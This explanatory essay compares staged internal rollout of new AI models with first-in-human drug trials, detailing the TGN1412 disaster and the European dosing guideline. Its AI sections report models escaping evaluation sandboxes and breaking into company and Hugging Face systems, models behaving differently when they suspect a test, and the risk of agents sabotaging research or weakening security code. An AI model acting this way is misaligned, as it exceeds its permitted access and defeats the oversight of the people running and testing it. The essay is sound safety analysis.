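# Staged rollout of new AI models inside the companies that build them, compared with first-in-human drug trials

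## What internal rollout and first-in-human trials are

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of Claude), use each new model internally before they offer it to anyone else. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and answer questions, often for weeks and sometimes for months. Each time, someone has to decide whether to give the model to all staff on the first day or to start with a few people and look for problems while the rest wait. Drug developers face a similar decision when they first give a new compound to people. Since a disastrous trial in London in 2006, they have generally given it to one or two people and waited before giving it to more. The question is whether AI companies should also start with a few people and wait.

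### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the staff and systems of the company that built it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that deployment begins when the system does useful work, so a tool still under construction does not count. In practice that boundary is blurry, because a company can give staff a snapshot, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, and continue training the model.

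The length of the internal period varies a good deal. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes the February date from the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known behaviour.

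*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company can keep a system internal for its entire working life. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the companies do reserve models for internal use, those models will be rolled out only to staff.

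Stix and colleagues distinguish between internal models available to the whole company, to selected teams, and to a handful of people such as the leadership. They also count other AI systems as possible users. They separately classify what the model itself may do. It may have permission to read the company's code, research and security arrangements, to write new code and datasets, or to execute actions, such as merging its own code into the company's codebase without a human reviewer. The same model can therefore be fairly harmless in one part of the company and powerful in another. It exposes the company to little risk when an employee asks it questions in a chat window, but to more when it works as an agent, using tools to take actions such as running code over many steps.

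OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. During internal deployment, staff use it for real work outside the sandbox. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and OpenAI treats this step as a large change in risk. From then on, the company relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's own good behaviour.

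OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000, and use was still climbing fast. Agent hours are about the right measure of exposure, but they are a poor measure of how much useful research gets done. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

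Employees outside research do this too. The average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI now gets more than 85% of their model output through Codex, the company's agent product. Kwon and Casper note that Anthropic's chief executive put the share of internal code written by AI at about 90%. When a company like this switches everyone to a new model on one day, the new model starts writing most of the company's code that day.

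### Why an unreleased model can do harm

In many industries, a product cannot hurt outsiders until it leaves the premises. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* gives the example of a car prototype, which doesn't endanger pedestrians in town while it is driven only on company grounds, even if its brakes are bad. The essay argues that an AI company is more like a laboratory that handles pathogens, where a lapse inside the building can become a problem outside it. For example, an AI agent that helps write the company's security code could weaken the code that confines it. A commenter thought test aircraft were a better comparison, and the author replied that the pathogen comparison also captures breaches that cannot be undone.

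Delaney and colleagues list three kinds of damage: sabotage of the company's own research, including the training of later models; direct misuse, such as a large cyberattack; and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Any of these could be caused by a person using the model or by the model acting on its own initiative. Internal versions sometimes run with fewer safeguards because researchers have legitimate uses for a "helpful-only" variant that complies with every request.

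An unreleased model can harm a third party. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls that separated them from the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most active of them was a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞. A slower rollout to staff would probably not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during an evaluation rather than during daily work.

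Testing a model before internal use helps, and OpenAI requires it, but it can't fully establish how the model will behave in use. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when an engineer gives it a real task on a real server. Tests also cover only what their designers thought of. Stix and colleagues expect developers to learn much of what an internal system can do by using it, and to find some of its faults only after something has gone wrong. On this view, the first week of internal use is already an experiment, which the company can choose to run with or without a plan.

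### First-in-human trials

A first-in-human trial is the first study in which researchers give a new drug to people, usually a few healthy volunteers. For many cancer drugs, the participants are patients, because the compounds are too toxic to give to healthy people. The trial's main purpose is to find out what the drug does to the body and which doses people can tolerate. Researchers mostly leave testing whether it treats the disease to later trials.

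Before a drug is given to people, toxicologists give it to animals at rising doses, usually in one rodent and one non-rodent species, to learn which organs it damages and at what doses. Researchers use those results, and what they know of how the drug acts, to choose a starting dose for people that leaves a wide margin of safety. Drugs can affect people differently than animals, so researchers run the human trial as though the animal results might be wrong.

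The volunteers enter in cohorts, which are groups tested at the same dose. The first cohort might have eight people, six on the drug and two on an inactive substitute, who stay in a clinic while doctors monitor their heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood chemistry. If they tolerate the drug well, a new cohort gets a higher dose. Raising the dose from cohort to cohort under a stated rule is called dose escalation. The rule often depends on dose-limiting toxicities, side effects that the trial plan defines in advance as serious enough to count against raising the dose.

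Doctors can also spread the risk within a cohort over time by first exposing one or a few members, called sentinels, while the rest wait. They look for harms during the observation interval, which is the time between one exposure and the next. In the 2006 TGN1412 trial, the clinic dosed six volunteers within minutes of one another, and all six became gravely ill.

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that halts further exposure when it is met. The condition might be one life-threatening reaction, or the same moderate reaction in several people. It is set in advance because the people running a trial want it to succeed and have usually spent years getting to it. If an ambiguous symptom appears on the second day, they are likely to find reasons to continue unless they have already decided what would make them stop.

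A sentinel protects the other volunteers only if the harm appears before they get the drug. Doctors who watch a volunteer for a day will see a reaction that comes on within an hour, but if the damage takes a month to appear, the whole cohort will have had the drug by then.

### The proposal in its simplest form

A staged rollout means giving access in steps, each step depending on what the company saw in the one before. Carried over from the clinic, it has three parts:

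- A small first group gets the new model, while everyone else stays on the old one.
- A waiting period follows, of a length the company has set beforehand, in which people and monitoring software go through what the model did.
- Written rules say what would stop the rollout, for instance an agent that works around an access restriction, and who has the authority to stop it.

Drug-trial terms translate fairly easily to internal rollout. A cohort is a group of staff who receive the same access, and the sentinel is the first few of them to receive it. Some of the tools for monitoring the model already exist. OpenAI has built a monitor that reviews an entire long agent session for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint, and that can pause the session.

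The rollout's equivalent of a dose is less clear. The number of users is the obvious candidate, but permissions matter at least as much. Ten engineers whose agents can change live systems without review may well create more exposure than a thousand employees using a chat window. A sensible rollout would probably have to increase both the number of users and the permissions, perhaps at different times.

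Staff who have to wait for a new model are at a disadvantage, and they notice it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, on the months when only OpenAI had access to its Astra model. Sottiaux called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" of that time, and wrote that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression of the company's own product, and no measurement supports it, but it explains why a manager with a deadline would resent being in the second cohort.

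### Rollout to staff and release to the public

Staged public release is a different and much more familiar practice, in which a company widens access among customers, first to a few partners, then to paying subscribers, then to everyone. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its own staff had already been using a version for six weeks. A company that releases a model to customers in stages may still have given it to every employee on the first day.

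Internal and public rollouts also guard against somewhat different risks. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface with limited permissions, as Kwon and Casper describe, and much of the worry is that some of them will try to misuse it. Employees are fewer and better known to the company, but some can rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other internal systems. When something goes wrong after public release, users complain and journalists write about it, but outsiders hear of an internal problem only if the company chooses or is required to disclose it.

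Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that companies often stage their public releases, but that it was unclear from public information whether they do anything similar for their own staff. A few signs of internal staging have appeared since. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025) includes a question to companies about the safety testing they require before "broad internal deployment", wording that allows for a narrower stage beforehand. In February 2026, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for testing Mythos Preview before wide internal use.

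No published proposal seems to combine a small first group of staff, a waiting period and stopping rules in the way drug trials do, although one may well exist in internal company documents. The closest work draws other lessons from medicine and related fields. Stix and colleagues reviewed several safety-critical industries, including novel drugs, but focused mostly on biological agents, chemicals and pesticides. They recommend levels of access based on need and perhaps security clearance, which would determine who may use a model but not the order in which they get it. Kwon and Casper cite drug trials to make a point about disclosure. American drug companies must send the regulator their protocols and results before and during testing, whereas AI developers' duties apply mainly at release, although some recent laws cover internal use. Delaney and colleagues want a written safety argument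 whenever a substantially more capable model goes into internal use, with counts of the staff at each level of access. A company could follow all these recommendations and still give all its cleared staff the new model at once. Staggering their access as a clinic staggers doses is, for now, an idea to be tested rather than an established practice.

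## The TGN1412 trial of 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein made to attach to one particular target in the body. TeGenero, a small German company, developed it in the hope of treating rheumatoid arthritis and leukaemia. The target was CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals before it acts, one through the receptor that recognises a specific foreign protein and another through CD28. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* describes this requirement as a safeguard against accidental activation, but TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone.

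In rodents, the antibody mainly boosted regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. This was the reason for using a drug that activates T cells to treat arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints. The immunologist Peter Lachmann examined this reasoning in the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). He found it surprising that the drug should favour one kind of T cell, because most T cells carry its target, CD28. TeGenero's scientists had proposed that ordinary T cells react first and release a substance that makes the regulatory cells multiply and take control. Lachmann pointed out that this depends on a balance between the two populations, which may differ between species.

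### The plan

TeGenero hired Parexel, a contract research company, to run the trial in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The plan was to test four rising doses, from 0.1 to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, in four cohorts of eight healthy volunteers. In each cohort, six would get the drug and two a salt-water placebo. The next cohort would get a higher dose only after at least 14 days and with a safety board's agreement.

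The trial was staged between dose levels, but the protocol set no interval between volunteers in the same cohort. The volunteers' information sheet mentioned staggered dosing, but only "for practical reasons". Neither the medical assessor at the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), nor the local ethics committee questioned this. The committee had even received an immunologist's letter that discussed the risk of a dangerous release of inflammatory signals and described it as low but impossible to exclude.

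The design was ordinary for its time. The Royal Statistical Society obtained summaries of other first-in-human trials through a freedom of information request. Among those that compared a drug with a placebo or other control in healthy volunteers, the median first cohort was also eight people, six of whom received the drug.

### 13 March 2006

The first infusion began at 8:00 a.m. and the others followed at ten-minute intervals. Each infusion lasted three to six minutes. The second and eighth men got the placebo. By a few minutes after 9:00, all six men in the treatment group had received the drug.

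Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues were among the hospital doctors who took over the men's care, and had no ties to either company. They describe the men's reactions in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006). Five of the six men developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had lower back pain by 95 minutes. Vomiting, diarrhoea and restlessness followed, and several men shook with chills. Every man's blood pressure fell between 3 hours 30 minutes and 4 hours 40 minutes after infusion, and their temperatures rose to about 40°C. One man showed signs of respiratory failure five hours after his infusion.

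The men were having a cytokine storm. Cytokines are proteins that immune cells use to signal each other, and some of them cause inflammation. One of these, tumour necrosis factor alpha, rose from about 3 picograms per millilitre of blood to 1,760 within an hour, and to nearly 4,700 within four. Inflammation on this scale makes blood vessels leak, so blood pressure drops and organs begin to fail. A blood test could have given an early warning, but the clinic sent its samples to an outside laboratory and did not have the results while the men were deteriorating. Their doctors first gave them a steroid about five and a half hours after infusion.

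Twelve hours after his infusion, one man was not getting enough oxygen even with a supplemental supply, and doctors put him on a ventilator. They feared the others would deteriorate too and moved them to intensive care around midnight. All six had lung injury, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting.

All six men survived. Four left intensive care within a week, and the other two stayed for 11 and 21 days. The sickest man had tissue die on his fingers and all his toes. During the following month, the men's skin peeled and their muscles were weak, and five had trouble concentrating or finding words. *Living in LALA land?*, a 2024 review of antibody design, notes that some had permanent injuries.

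### How many men a longer interval would have spared

Suntharalingam and colleagues give ranges rather than a separate onset time for each man, so the timing can be reconstructed only roughly. The first man's symptoms must have begun between about 8:50 and 9:35. The table shows how many men would have received the drug if the staff had stopped dosing when the first man developed a headache or back pain, or when his blood pressure fell, assuming the same order of drug and placebo.

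| Time between volunteers | Given the drug before the first man's headache or back pain | Given the drug before his blood pressure fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 2 hours | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 day | 1 | 1 |

With ten minutes between doses, even a very alert team would have spared two men at most. With two hours, the outcome depends partly on the doctors' judgement. Headaches are common in drug trials, even among people on placebo, and a doctor might well have given the first man a painkiller and carried on. If the team had waited for his blood pressure to fall, a second man might already have had the drug. The two-hour figure also looks better because the second volunteer happened to get the placebo. If he had been given the drug, the last column would read two or three. A one-day interval would have required much less judgement, because the first man was in intensive care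 16 hours after his infusion.

One sick volunteer would probably have been enough to stop the trial. All six men given the drug fell ill, and neither of the two given placebo did. The Royal Statistical Society ran a standard significance test on this result and got a P-value of 0.036, which is only modest evidence by the usual conventions. Yet nobody doubted that the drug was to blame, because healthy men don't develop this illness after an infusion of saline, and the timing fitted.

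The working party also gave an example that shows why a first reaction is so informative. Suppose a researcher is 99% sure that a drug harms one person in 1,000, but sees a 1% chance that it harms 80% of people. The chance that the first volunteer is harmed is then about 0.9%:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.009

If that volunteer is harmed, the researcher should be about 89% sure that the drug is the dangerous kind, since that possibility accounted for 0.008 of the 0.009 chance of harm. The chance of harm to the next volunteer rises to about 71%. A clinic that doses the next person before the first has had time to react can't use this information when deciding whether to continue.

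Waiting a day between volunteers would have added only a week to each cohort, in a trial that already had two-week gaps between cohorts. The working party suggested a quicker arrangement, in which the clinic treats volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, and waits after each pair. This also guarantees that somebody in the first pair gets the drug. In the TGN1412 trial, one of the first four volunteers, chosen at random, got the placebo. If he had been treated first, the doctors would have learned nothing about the drug by observing him before treating the next volunteer.

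### The first man

No interval between infusions would have protected the first man, who can be identified by his dose of 8.4 milligrams in Suntharalingam and colleagues' table of patients. He spent seven days in intensive care, needed a pressurised mask to breathe, and was treated for a suspected hospital-acquired blood infection. The two men who became sickest had their infusions at 8:30 and 8:40, so a two-hour interval would very probably have spared both.

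The first man might have been worse off if he had been dosed alone. The doctors moved him to intensive care partly because they had seen another man collapse. But the clinic would have had one emergency to deal with instead of six. Staggering the doses could have reduced the number of men harmed from six to one. Protecting the first man too would have required a lower dose, or a decision not to give him the drug.

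### Why the animals gave no warning

TeGenero had tested the antibody in monkeys, including cynomolgus macaques, at up to 50 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times the dose the men received. The animals showed no sign of illness. The macaques seemed to be a good stand-in for humans because the drug appeared to bind to their CD28 just as it did to human CD28.

Humans and macaques differ in which cells carry CD28. Effector memory T cells, which remain after past infections, can respond quickly and release large amounts of cytokines. In humans these cells carry CD28, and their activation drove the cytokine storm. The same cells in macaques lack CD28, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, so the drug could not bind to them. Nobody knew this in 2006. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, a 2016 review, working out the science took six years.

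Tests on human cells in a dish could also mislead. Stebbings and colleagues (2007), in *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, got human white blood cells to release large amounts of cytokines by fixing the antibody to a surface. Earlier work reported in the Royal Statistical Society's document had found that the antibody showed its unusual activating power in the laboratory only when fixed this way. In the body, other cells can probably hold the antibody in place.

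There were some hints beforehand. Two cytokines had risen in the macaques, by about 18 times at the top dose, although the most worrying ones had not. Lachmann notes that the investigators gave this little weight. In November 2005, four months before the trial, Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences had also warned that most antibodies of this type are so specific to their human targets that they may have little effect in test animals.

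### Why the starting dose was too high

TeGenero calculated its starting dose from the highest dose that had done the monkeys no visible harm. Sims retraces the calculation in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*. Adjusting for body size converted the monkeys' dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram to a human equivalent of 16. The usual tenfold safety margin would have given a starting dose of 1.6, but the company chose 0.1, a 160-fold margin. Even this larger margin depended on the assumption that monkeys and people respond to the drug in similar ways.

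Sims, who worked at the drug company AstraZeneca, then asked how much of the target the dose would cover. In a 70-kilogram man, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram comes to 7 milligrams. Spread through 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that is a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. Half of the CD28 molecules are occupied when the concentration of free antibody is 1.88, a figure known as the dissociation constant. The occupied share is approximately:

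concentration ÷ (concentration + dissociation constant) = 18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.88) ≈ 0.91

The first dose was enough to occupy about 90% of the target, after a small correction in the calculation for antibody that had already attached to it.

High occupancy at the starting dose may be acceptable for a drug that blocks its target, since a blocker often has to occupy most of the target before it has any effect. TGN1412 activated its target, and an activating drug can have a large effect at low occupancy. Sims thought an occupancy below 10% more suitable, which meant starting at about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of the dose the men received. Breckenridge (2006), in *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines*, a presentation for the MHRA, put the lowest dose likely to have an effect at 0.005 milligrams per kilogram, a twentieth of the dose they received.

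A low starting dose only postpones the problem unless the later increases are also careful. Sims points out that the doses must eventually reach the range where the drug acts. She suggested splitting a dose over three days, with 10% on the first, 30% on the second and 60% on the third. This spreads out each volunteer's exposure, so it can protect the first person as well as those who follow.

### What the investigations concluded

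The MHRA suspended the trial on 14 March and published its final report in late May. The agency found no errors in how the drug had been made, diluted or given, and concluded that the most likely cause of the men's illness was an unpredicted biological effect, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Parexel back in hot water over drug trial errors* (2006). Inspectors did find lapses at Parexel, but the agency did not blame the illness on them. The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* mentions the lack of a formal arrangement for 24-hour medical cover, and The Independent's *Watchdog condemns drug trial firm* adds errors with contracts and patient records.

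Lawyers for the men called the report a "whitewash", according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. The MHRA was in an awkward position because it had approved the trial. Its finding that Parexel had given the drug according to the protocol seems sound but not very reassuring, because the protocol allowed the clinic to dose the whole cohort before anyone had time to react.

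The British government also appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to advise on future trials. The group concluded that the cytokine storm came from the drug acting on its intended target, and that the animal studies had failed to predict a safe dose even though TeGenero had met the formal requirements. Its final report, published in December 2006, made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*).

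The group wanted the first dose of a higher-risk drug to go to one person, with a wait before anyone else received it. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported this advice from the interim version in July, along with the group's suggestion that patients might sometimes be more suitable than healthy volunteers. The group recommended basing the starting dose on all the relevant evidence, including how the drug affects human cells, rather than on the highest harmless dose in animals. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* reports that the group also wanted regulators to consult independent specialists.

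The group aimed these precautions at higher-risk drugs. The Royal Statistical Society's working party went further and called simultaneous dosing inappropriate in any genuine first-in-human trial. Its summary allowed an exception where the sponsor could show that the risk was very low. The working party also wanted every protocol to state and justify the interval between dosing one volunteer and the next, and to give the time needed for laboratory results. European regulators issued a guideline in 2007.

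### The drug's return

After TeGenero went bankrupt, a Russian company later took up the antibody under the name TAB08 and gave it to healthy volunteers, starting at about a thousandth of the 2006 dose. It raised the dose in steps to about 0.007 milligrams per kilogram, and no volunteer had a cytokine storm. That top dose is slightly above the level at which Breckenridge expected the first effects, and seven times the starting dose that Sims proposed. If TeGenero had started at the level either of them suggested, the first man would probably not have been seriously harmed.

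## The European guideline written after TGN1412

The guideline that European regulators issued in 2007 and revised in 2017 describes, step by step, how to give a new drug to a few people and decide whether to continue. An AI company modeling its internal rollout on drug trials would mostly be copying this document. The guideline includes numbers for some steps, but for many others the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) has to choose a number and justify it.

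The European Medicines Agency published the first draft of its *Guideline on requirements for first-in-man clinical trials* in March 2007, a year after the TGN1412 trial. The draft covered only drugs that gave particular cause for concern because of how they acted, what they acted on, or how poorly animals could model their effects in people. Its examples included drugs that strongly activate CD28, as TGN1412 did. The final version took effect that September.

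The agency revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016. It adopted the new text in July 2017 as *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*. In August 2026, the agency's web page *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* still listed that revision as current.

### Setting the starting dose

The older way to choose a first dose starts with the no observed adverse effect level, the highest dose that caused no visible harm in test animals. A newer way starts with the minimal anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL, the lowest dose likely to have any effect in a person. Sims preferred the newer method, asking, "Why start with the highest dose you think is safe?"

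For TGN1412, the two methods gave very different answers. In the animal method, as the 2026 review *Beyond Body Weight* describes it, researchers convert the animal dose with a factor that relates each species' weight to its surface area. The standard factors are 12 for a macaque and 37 for an adult human, so the monkeys' harmless dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram becomes:

50 × 12 ÷ 37 ≈ 16 milligrams per kilogram

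TeGenero's safety margin brought this down to 0.1.

For the MABEL, Sims used a laboratory experiment on human T cells. The mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was developed began to make the cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. A 70-kilogram man has about 2,500 millilitres of blood plasma, so the dose that would produce the same concentration in him is:

0.1 × 2,500 ÷ 70 ≈ 3.6 micrograms per kilogram

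The men received 100 micrograms per kilogram, about 28 times the estimated dose. The estimate is rough because nobody knew how the mouse antibody's potency compared with TGN1412's, but it is still far lower than the dose the monkey data suggested.

The two methods can also give similar doses. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* describes how researchers chose the first dose of an antibody that directs T cells against tumours. They found the concentration that had a tenth of the maximum effect in a cell-killing test, and calculated that a dose of 4.9 nanograms per kilogram would produce that concentration in a patient. The animal results, with a tenfold safety factor, gave 3.2 nanograms per kilogram, and the researchers started at 3. The choice of method hardly matters when the two figures are this close, but a large gap is a reason to ask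 whether the animals respond to the drug as people do.

In its 2007 draft, the European Medicines Agency told sponsors of high-risk drugs to calculate the starting dose from both the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) and the animal no-effect level, and to use the lower result. The 2017 revision leaves more to judgement. Healthy volunteers should start below the dose expected to have a pharmacological effect, unless the sponsor has a robust scientific reason to start higher. Depending on how uncertain the evidence is, the sponsor can base the dose on the MABEL, the pharmacologically active dose or the animal no-effect level. The agency prescribes no particular safety factor, but the one the sponsor then applies should reflect, among other things, how new the drug is, how long its effects last and how relevant the animals were.

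Specialists have moved towards using the MABEL, the newer method, to set the first dose of potent drugs that stimulate the immune system. *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a 2026 review, recommends it as the main basis for that dose because such drugs can cause cytokine storms at exposures that looked safe in animals. In some trials with patients, however, the agency accepts a higher starting dose, with an explanation, because a very low one may be wrong for someone who is seriously ill and has little time to benefit.

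### The sentinel and the interval

Under the 2017 revision, one volunteer in each cohort should receive the active drug before the others. If the trial has a placebo group, the clinic can give one person the drug and another the placebo at the same time, much as the Royal Statistical Society had suggested.

The agency expects a sentinel at every dose level, including in trials where volunteers take the drug repeatedly. A sponsor that proposes to omit one must give a scientific reason. Sentinels can become more important as a trial goes on, for example when small increases in dose start to produce large increases in effect, or when the drug has occupied nearly all of its target. A clinic that used a sentinel only for the first cohort would lack this protection at higher doses, where harm is more likely.

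The agency sets no standard interval. The sponsor has to derive one from how the drug's concentration rises and falls, when its effects appear, and how much remains unknown. If a tablet has a half-life of 12 hours, the amount in the blood halves every 12 hours and about 6% is left after two days, so a two-day wait covers most of the volunteer's exposure. An antibody with a half-life of two weeks would still be at about 90% of its original concentration. Two days would be long enough to see an immediate reaction, such as a cytokine storm, but not a harm that builds up over weeks. A drug that binds permanently to its target may also keep acting after it has left the blood, so the sponsor can't always rely on concentration alone.

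Regulators gave more specific advice at a 2018 meeting, reported in *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019). They favoured dosing the sentinels at least 24 to 48 hours before everyone else, depending on the drug's half-life. In a vaccine trial described in *Photochemical Internalization Enhanced Vaccination Is Safe, and Gives Promising Cellular Immune Responses*, the investigators treated one sentinel and reviewed at least 40 hours of safety data, then did the same with a second sentinel before treating the remaining four participants. They made similar checks before the second and third doses.

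The interval has to end with a defined review of everything known about the sentinel. If a stopping rule has been met, nobody else in the cohort gets the drug.

### Reviewing the data before the next cohort

The next cohort can start only after the clinic has treated everyone in the current one and the sponsor has reviewed the results. The European Medicines Agency wants the protocol to state in advance which data are needed to decide whether to proceed, how many volunteers must have completed the planned visits, and how long the review will take. Volunteers who dropped out still count in the review if they received even one dose. Otherwise, the safety record could omit someone who left because the drug made him ill.

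The agency sometimes lets a sponsor go ahead without all the measurements of the drug's concentration or effects, but not without the safety data. Each review also has to cover all earlier cohorts. Suppose the protocol requires 48 hours of safety data per volunteer, and someone in the first cohort falls ill on day seven, after the second cohort has started. The next review has to include that illness, even though the first cohort already passed its own review.

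A protocol can let the sponsor extend the review if something unexpected turns up. To shorten the review, the sponsor needs a substantial amendment, which is a change to the approved plan that has to be authorised before it takes effect. This is a useful safeguard because a team under pressure is much more likely to ask for less time than for more.

### Limits on dose steps and exposure

The sponsor must state the largest multiple by which the dose can rise from one cohort to the next, and the largest number of cohorts. The agency doesn't say what the multiple should be. The steps should be smaller when harm rises more steeply with dose, or when doctors could miss the early signs of a serious or irreversible harm. Formal statistical methods can help choose the next dose, but the guideline does not require a particular method.

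If the liver can clear only so much of a drug at a time, the body's exposure to it may rise much faster than the dose. The agency therefore asks sponsors to plan dose steps around expected exposure, and to take smaller steps late in the trial if exposure is rising disproportionately.

Each part of the trial also needs a maximum exposure, which the sponsor cannot exceed without a substantial amendment. For healthy volunteers, this maximum should generally stay within the range where the drug is expected to have its pharmacological effect. Once the drug has fully blocked or activated its target, a higher dose adds risk with little prospect of further benefit. The agency considers it inappropriate to look for the highest tolerable dose in healthy people, since that usually means raising the dose until someone can't tolerate the drug.

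The sponsor has to compare this limit with the highest exposure in any one volunteer, not with the cohort's average. If the maximum is 100 units and a cohort averages 80, a single volunteer reaching 110 meets the stopping criterion.

### The stopping rules

The protocol has to say, without ambiguity, what would stop the dosing of one volunteer, the rest of a cohort, an increase in dose, the start of the next part, and the whole trial. The same criteria can serve for several of these. For trials in healthy volunteers, the 2017 revision sets two minimum criteria, either of which is enough:

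- one volunteer has a serious adverse reaction;
- two volunteers in the same cohort have severe adverse reactions that are not serious, whether or not the same organ system is involved.

Here, a "serious" reaction is one with a grave outcome, such as death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. "Severe" describes intensity, so a very bad headache can be severe without being serious. In both cases, the drug need only be a possible cause of the reaction.

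These criteria would not have helped in the TGN1412 trial without a longer interval between doses. All six men had received the drug by about 9:10, the earliest the clinic could have seen severe headaches in two of them. Falling blood pressure, the first clearly serious sign, came more than two hours later. If the clinic had dosed one man first as a sentinel and waited a day, the criteria would have stopped the trial before anyone else received the drug.

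Those rules would also have let the clinic continue if the sentinel volunteer had suffered nothing worse than a severe headache. The agency tells sponsors to consider further rules for milder reactions, taking into account how many people have them, whether one person has several at once, and whether similar drugs have caused problems. It also recommends comparing volunteers' measurements with their own earlier ones. A liver enzyme level can double and still be within the normal range, so a rule based only on that range would miss the change.

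*The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* (Reijntjes, Albayaty and colleagues, 2018) reports a related warning from David Jones, a toxicologist at the MHRA, the British regulator. Jones had noticed a belief that effects caused by a drug's intended action should not count as adverse, although TGN1412 had harmed the men through such an effect. He thought another tragedy was possible as long as people held this belief.

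### Who decides, and what a restart requires

The European Medicines Agency leaves the decision to continue with the sponsor and the investigators, but they must decide who does what before the trial begins. The protocol names the members of any safety review group, what the group may decide, and how each member is connected to the sponsor. The group must put its conclusions in writing before the trial can move on. The agency advises the sponsor to consider including experts from outside the study but does not require it.

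Each stopping rule must also specify whether the halt is final or temporary. After a temporary halt, the trial can restart without new approval only if the review's conclusion fully meets conditions already written into the protocol. For example, a protocol might allow a restart if an illness turns out to be food poisoning. If the conclusion does not meet those conditions, the sponsor must submit a substantial amendment that justifies the new dosing and the decision to continue, and describes any changes, such as closer monitoring.

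When the results at one dose meet a rule against going higher, the agency considers it unacceptable for the sponsor to repeat that dose in new people. The protocol may allow only a lower or intermediate dose. Without this restriction, a sponsor could keep repeating a dose until a cohort happened to tolerate it.

### What changed between 2007 and 2017

| | Draft of March 2007 | Revision of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
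| Drugs covered | Potentially high-risk drugs | All new chemical and biological drugs, except gene and cell therapies |
| Parts of the trial covered | First single dose and rising single doses | Also repeated doses and protocols that combine several parts |
| Starting dose | The lowest of the calculated values | Below the active dose in healthy volunteers, unless the sponsor justifies more |
| Within a cohort | A wait after the first, second and later volunteers | One sentinel, or a pair with placebo, then a wait before the rest |
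| Maximum exposure | No requirement to set one | Set in advance for each part of the trial |
| Stopping criteria | Required, with no numbers | Required, with minimum numbers for healthy volunteers |
| Independent oversight | Consider an independent board, and justify not having one | Consider including outside experts |

The draft was stricter than the revision in some respects. It called for waits throughout a cohort, whereas the revision lets the clinic treat everyone after the sentinel together. The draft also called for a justification if there was no independent board. But it applied only to high-risk drugs, and the precautions in the revision cover far more trials.

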